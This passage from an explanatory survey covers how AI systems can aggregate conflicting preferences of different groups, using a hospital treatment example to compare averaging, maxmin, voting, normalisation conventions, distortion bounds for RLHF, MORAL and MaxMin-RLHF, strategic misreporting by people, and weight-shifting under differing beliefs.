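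Maxmin rules this out. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) bases this rule on the egalitarian principle that society should maximise the utility of whoever has the least. But the size of the groups no longer matters, so the hospital would choose the gentle treatment even if only one person in a thousand were type B.

Voting needs no information about how strongly people feel, so it is easy to carry out, but this is also why it overrides type B. With three or more options, majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of people rank three treatments X, Y, Z, a third Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, every treatment loses to another by two to one. The Borda count avoids cycles, but adding or removing an option that nobody would choose can change the winner. As an example of such limits, An and Du cite Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for ranking three or more options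 can respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair using only people's rankings of that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator.

Pareto optimality is hard to object to but rules out few options. In the example, both treatments satisfy it, and so does any lottery between them. It is more useful when compromises are available. Suppose a moderate treatment has a reward of 0.6 for type A and −1 for type B. A lottery that gave the aggressive treatment a quarter of the time and the gentle one otherwise would also give type B −1, but would give type A only 0.25, so Pareto optimality rules out that lottery. The moderate treatment has the highest weighted sum of rewards if type A's weight is between 0.63 and 0.88. Type A's share of the population is 0.7, so averaging would choose the moderate treatment, while maxmin would still choose the gentle one.

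If the hospital can treat people differently, much of the conflict disappears. Giving each type its preferred treatment earns 0.7 on average, compared with 0 for giving everyone the gentle treatment and −0.5 for the aggressive one. The hospital can still benefit if it identifies the types imperfectly. Letting everyone choose for themselves earns 0.49, if we count choices against a person's own reward function as mistakes. Assigning treatments by role earns only 0.25 in the earlier population of doctors and patients, because both types occur in both roles. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues likewise let each cluster of people have its own policy. But some decisions can't be made separately for each person. In WeBuildAI, each food donation went to one recipient, so the system combined the participants' models by voting. One person's treatment can also affect others, as when heavy use of an antibiotic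 makes bacteria resistant.

### Comparing one person's reward with another's

Averaging assumes that a unit of reward means the same for everyone, which we can't confirm from choices alone. Economists and philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility. In the earlier case where type B was four times as consistent as type A, Δ for type B was only −1 and the average was +0.4. A hospital that averages would then choose the aggressive treatment, although the votes and the Borda count would not change. Analysts usually deal with the problem by normalising, which means adopting a convention that puts everyone's rewards on one scale.

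The simplest convention is to give everyone the same β, which produces the −4. Its weakness is that people who decide more carefully appear to have stronger preferences, even when they don't.

Another convention, unit range, sets each person's least preferred option to 0 and their favourite to 1. With only two treatments, each type then has a difference of size 1, so averaging always agrees with the majority. With more options, the result can depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the hospital adds "no treatment", and type A rates it at −9, the gentle treatment at 0 and the aggressive one at 1. Type A's range is now 10, so rescaling shrinks the difference between the two real treatments to 0.1. If type B rates "no treatment" somewhere between the other two, the average difference becomes 0.07 − 0.3 = −0.23, and the hospital switches to the gentle treatment.

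Unit sum requires each person's rewards to add up to the same total. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) assumes this in part of its analysis. The requirement penalises people who like several options. If the total is 1, someone who likes only one of three treatments can give it a reward of 1, while someone who likes two equally can give each only 0.5. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead require each person's weights on the values to add up to 1, which rules out one person caring more than another about everything.

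*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) combines the goals of several experts. It divides each expert's inferred reward function by the total reward that a policy imitating that expert earns, which keeps one expert's large numbers from dominating the calculation. If we used this method to compare people, the result would depend on where each scale starts. Scores of 1 and 0 for type A give a difference of 1 after division, but scores of 3 and 2, which describe the same preference, give a difference of one third. With type B's scores at 0 and 4, the average difference is +0.4 in the first case and −0.07 in the second.

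Maxmin has the same problem because it compares levels of reward, while choices reveal only differences in reward. Suppose the hospital may also decide by lottery. All three assumptions in this table fit the same choices.

| Assumption | Maxmin policy |
|---|---|
| The gentle treatment is worth 0 to everyone | Gentle for everyone |
| The aggressive treatment is worth 0 to everyone | Aggressive for everyone |
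| The treatment a person likes less is worth 0 to them | Aggressive with probability 0.8 |

A variant minimises the largest loss that any group suffers compared with getting its preferred treatment, so the result doesn't depend on where each group's zero is set. Type B would lose 4 from the aggressive treatment and type A would lose 1 from the gentle one, so the variant selects the gentle one if lotteries aren't allowed. The groups' rewards must still share a common unit, because rescaling type B's difference to −1 would make the two losses equal.

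Other facts about people's lives can help us judge which type has more at stake, though more choices of the same kind won't settle it. If type B would lose their jobs and type A would avoid a few weeks of discomfort, most people would agree that type B has more at stake. That is a moral judgement, and a hospital makes a similar one when it applies a normalisation without examining it.

### How much average reward comparisons can lose

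Suppose that a common scale does exist, but that a system sees only people's pairwise comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment*, by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, measures how much average utility this can cost. For a given method and population,

distortion = highest average utility of any policy / average utility of the method's policy

The method's overall distortion is its highest distortion for any population. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half of the highest possible average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang assume that each option's utility to each person is between 0 and 1, that everyone compares options according to the Bradley–Terry model with the same β, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited.

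They find the best guarantee for Nash learning from human feedback, a method that does not fit a reward function. It looks for a policy, possibly a random mixture of answers, that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any other policy. If U is the average utility of this policy and U\* is the highest possible, the proof takes only a few steps. In the Bradley–Terry model, the win rate rises most steeply when two options are equally good, with a slope of β/4, and flattens out for large differences. This gives an upper limit on how often the chosen policy can beat the best one:

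win rate − ½ ≤ (β/4) U − (σ(β) − ½) U\*

where σ is the logistic function. The left side is at least 0, because the chosen policy wins at least half of the time. Rearranging gives

U\* / U ≤ (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

If people prefer an option worth 0 to an option worth 1 in 1% of comparisons, β is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34.

No method can guarantee less when each person answers only one comparison. Suppose 2.3% of people value option X at 1 and everything else at 0, while everyone else values X at 0 and every other option at 0.01. With β = 4.6, every comparison splits 50:50, so the data don't distinguish X from the other options, even though its average utility is 2.3 times that of any other.

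The treatment example fits this framework if we divide all rewards by 4 and set β to 4. Type A then values the aggressive treatment at 0.25 and the gentle one at 0, and type B values them at 0 and 1. The aggressive treatment wins 51.7% of comparisons, so Nash learning and fitting a pooled reward function both choose it. Its average utility is 0.175, compared with 0.3 for the gentle treatment, so the hospital chooses the worse treatment even though the ratio of 1.71 is within the guarantee of 2.07. The ratio also depends on where each type's zero point is set. If type A valued the treatments at 1 and 0.75, their choices would be the same but the ratio would be only 1.18.

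Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for chatbots, does worse. It fits one reward function to everyone's comparisons and trains the chatbot to maximise it. If there is no limit on how far training can change the chatbot, RLHF chooses the Borda winner. For large β, its distortion is at least about β, roughly twice that of Nash learning. Its distortion is never more than the square of the Nash limit, so it is at most 5.5 when β is 4.6.

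In practice, developers keep the trained chatbot close to the original model. Nash learning has the same guarantee under this constraint, measured against the best policy that stays equally close, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. In one example, most comparisons involve an answer c that the original model almost never gives. The fitted reward function predicts comparisons with c well but, as a result, ranks two other answers, a and b, in the wrong order. The chatbot can't give c often because it has to stay close to the original model, so it chooses between a and b and picks the wrong one. If the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

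These are worst cases, and the exponential one needs a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model gives. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang leave open how badly RLHF can do when the original model generates the answers for comparison. They analyse one prompt at a time, so their results don't cover errors in generalising from one prompt to another. They also point out that a high average can still be unfair to some people.

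### Learning a compromise from several experts

MORAL was an early attempt to build aggregation into IRL. It first infers a reward function from each expert's demonstrations, using a neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL. It then learns how much weight each reward function should get:

1. Start with a uniform prior over non-negative weights w.
2. Train an agent to maximise the reward function given by the average weights.
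3. Show an expert two examples of the agent's behaviour and ask which is better. MORAL picks a pair for which it is most uncertain about the answer.
4. Update the distribution over w with Bayes' rule and the Bradley–Terry model, and return to step 2.

Peschl and colleagues prove that, for fixed weights that add up to 1, the resulting policy is a compromise that minimises the weighted average of its KL divergences from the behaviour that maximum-entropy IRL predicts for each expert.

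One test of MORAL used a simulated burning building with six lost people. The agent earned a reward of 0.1 for every step it spent at a fire extinguisher, and it learned the value of rescuing people from 50 simulated demonstrations. A simulated expert then compared behaviours and preferred whichever saved more people, with time at the extinguisher as a tiebreaker. After ten comparisons, the agent consistently saved everyone but neglected the fire. After 25, it came close to the best trade-off. In a larger simulation, the agent had to weigh delivering packages against helping people, cleaning tiles and not breaking vases.

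In MORAL, whoever answers the comparisons in step 3 determines the aggregation rule. If a doctor answers them, the agent learns how a doctor would balance doctors' and patients' goals. If doctors and patients both answer, MORAL fits a single set of weights to their answers, which has all the problems of pooling. The burning-building test couldn't reveal this because it combined one expert's goal with a goal that the researchers wrote. MORAL can also reach only those Pareto-optimal policies that maximise some weighted sum of the rewards. If three policies give two experts rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), no weights select the third, although neither of the others is better for both experts.

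Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the expert's judgement with a fixed rule. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, uses expectation-maximisation to sort people into groups and fit a reward function to each group. It assigns each person entirely to the group whose reward function best explains their answers. It then trains a language model in rounds. In each round, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current model and adjusts the model to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

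To motivate this, they prove that a model trained on a single pooled reward function falls short of what is best for group u by at least

C × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and C depends on the details of the model and training. Small groups with unusual preferences therefore have the largest guaranteed shortfall. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. But when groups want different things, any single policy must fall short for at least one of them, including the maxmin policy, so the theorem is an argument against pooling more than an argument for maxmin.

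In a first experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a pooled reward function produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive and short ones. The two preferences were compatible, so this test did not require a hard compromise between the groups.

A second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 in place of human annotators. When the two groups of users were the same size, a pooled reward function predicted 67% of the first group's preferences and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of the first group's preferences and 42% of the second's, which is worse than guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.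 Each pair of figures gives the result for the first group, then the second.

| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Pooled reward, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Pooled reward, 10:1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The gap in the last row is large and appears in all three datasets, but MaxMin-RLHF learned its reward functions from equal groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Its advantage there is one to eight points, and each evaluation used only 50 prompts, so chance alone could move a win rate by about seven points. The experiment is better evidence that pooling harms minorities than that maxmin is the best remedy.

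Later work has clarified how maxmin relates to averaging. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a post-processing method for combining diverse preferences, shows that maxmin generalises the weighted sum:

max over policies of min over weights λ of Σ_k λ_k R_k(policy)

For any policy, the weighted sum of the groups' rewards is smallest when all the weight is on the worst-off group, so the inner minimum is that group's reward. A developer who uses a weighted sum chooses the weights λ in advance, while under maxmin the weights depend on which group is worst off. *MPO* also notes that both methods have practical limitations.

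### When people know that a system is learning from them

All these rules assume that people's behaviour reflects what they want. Suppose the hospital asks people to report Δ and averages their answers. If everyone is honest, the average is −0.5. But if everyone of type A reports 2 instead of 1, the average rises to +0.2 and they get the aggressive treatment. Type B can respond by exaggerating too, and then the answers contain little information about how strongly anyone feels. But in a majority vote between two treatments, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less.

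Fickinger and colleagues study multi-principal assistance games, in which a robot acts for several people whose reward functions it doesn't know. They apply a theorem by Allan Gibbard to the case where demonstrations matter to people only through their effect on the robot. In that case, a rule for choosing what the robot does can give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if it limits the robot to two possible outcomes, lets one person decide, or picks between such rules at random. The benchmark of Noothigattu and colleagues meets this condition because it imitates one randomly chosen teacher, but choosing among many actions by averaging many people's reward functions does not.

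Maximum-entropy IRL on pooled demonstrations is easy to manipulate, because the robot matches the average of the demonstrated feature counts. Suppose one of two doctors wants a system to prescribe the strong dose at 60% of visits, and the other demonstrates 40%. The first doctor can get 60% by demonstrating 80%. Fickinger and colleagues wrote a program that finds such misleading demonstrations and tested it on a simulated 5 × 6 grid with three features. A person with reward weights of (0.9, 1, 0) had no reason to mislead the robot when the other person's weights were (1, 0, 0), but had a reason when the other person's weights were (0, 0, 1).

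The incentive is weaker if people have to live with what they demonstrate. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, model a person as maximising

c × (reward from their own demonstration) + (expected reward from what the robot does later)

If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, honesty is always best when c is greater than M. For a single decision, this is because a person loses at least c by giving a misleading demonstration, and the robot's response can't be worth more than M.

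Smaller penalties also make lying beneficial less often. Suppose three people vote on three options, ties are broken at random, and each person's rewards add up to 1. If the other two vote for your second and third choices, an honest vote creates a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to you on average. Voting for your second choice makes it win, so you gain by lying if you value that option at more than 1/3, which is true for a third of all possible reward functions. If you also have to experience the option you vote for, with c = 1, you gain by lying only if twice the value of your second choice exceeds the value of your first choice plus 1/3, which is true for one ninth of them.

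A doctor who prescribes the wrong dose to influence a system harms a real patient, so doctors have a strong reason to be honest. A patient can exaggerate in a survey without doing such harm. Surveys are therefore easier to manipulate than treatment records, though they may be the only source of evidence about patients' goals. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from users' messages. In less than 24 hours, pranksters with almost nothing to lose had taught it to make racist comments by sending it many extreme messages.

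Economists often discourage lying by charging people for the effect of their answers on everyone else. Hospitals can hardly do this. Another approach is to train a decision rule so that people can gain little by lying. An and Du review this work, most of which concerns auctions. During training, an algorithm searches for profitable lies and penalises the rule for each one it finds. If the search misses some, the rule looks safe in training but people can still exploit it later.

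### When groups disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's argument for fixed weights assumes that everyone has the same beliefs, and Critch and Russell show that it fails when beliefs differ. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Half a cake is worth 20 to each of them, and a whole cake is worth 30. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

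Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't follow this policy because, ties aside, it either splits every cake or always gives the whole cake to the same person.

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of what each party expects according to its own beliefs at the start. After an observation o, this amounts to choosing the action that maximises

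w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o, a]

where Pⱼ(o) is the probability that party j gave to o beforehand. The weights therefore shift towards whoever predicted events better. If the cake is red and the initial weights are equal, giving it all to Alice scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3.

Suppose doctors and patients jointly commission a treatment system that starts by giving their rewards equal weight. The doctors expect a new drug to work for 80% of people, and the patients expect 40%. If the drug works for the first person, the doctors' weight rises to 67%. If it fails, their weight falls to 25%. After five successes in a row, the doctors have 97% of the weight, and the system gives very little weight to what the patients want.

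Both groups would have agreed to this in advance because each expected to be right. But they can't both be right, and the bet may leave them worse off overall. Betting produces a total utility of 30 whatever the cake's colour and leaves one person with nothing, whereas splitting the cake produces 40. Shifting the weights also penalises patients for a mistaken belief about a drug by ignoring their goals, although the mistake has no bearing on whether those goals matter.

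The result also assumes that both sides know each other's beliefs and that further discussion wouldn't change them. If the doctors are more optimistic because they have read a trial that the patients haven't seen, showing it to the patients would be better than betting on the outcome. Only the disagreement that remains afterwards would give the two groups a reason to agree to shifting weights.
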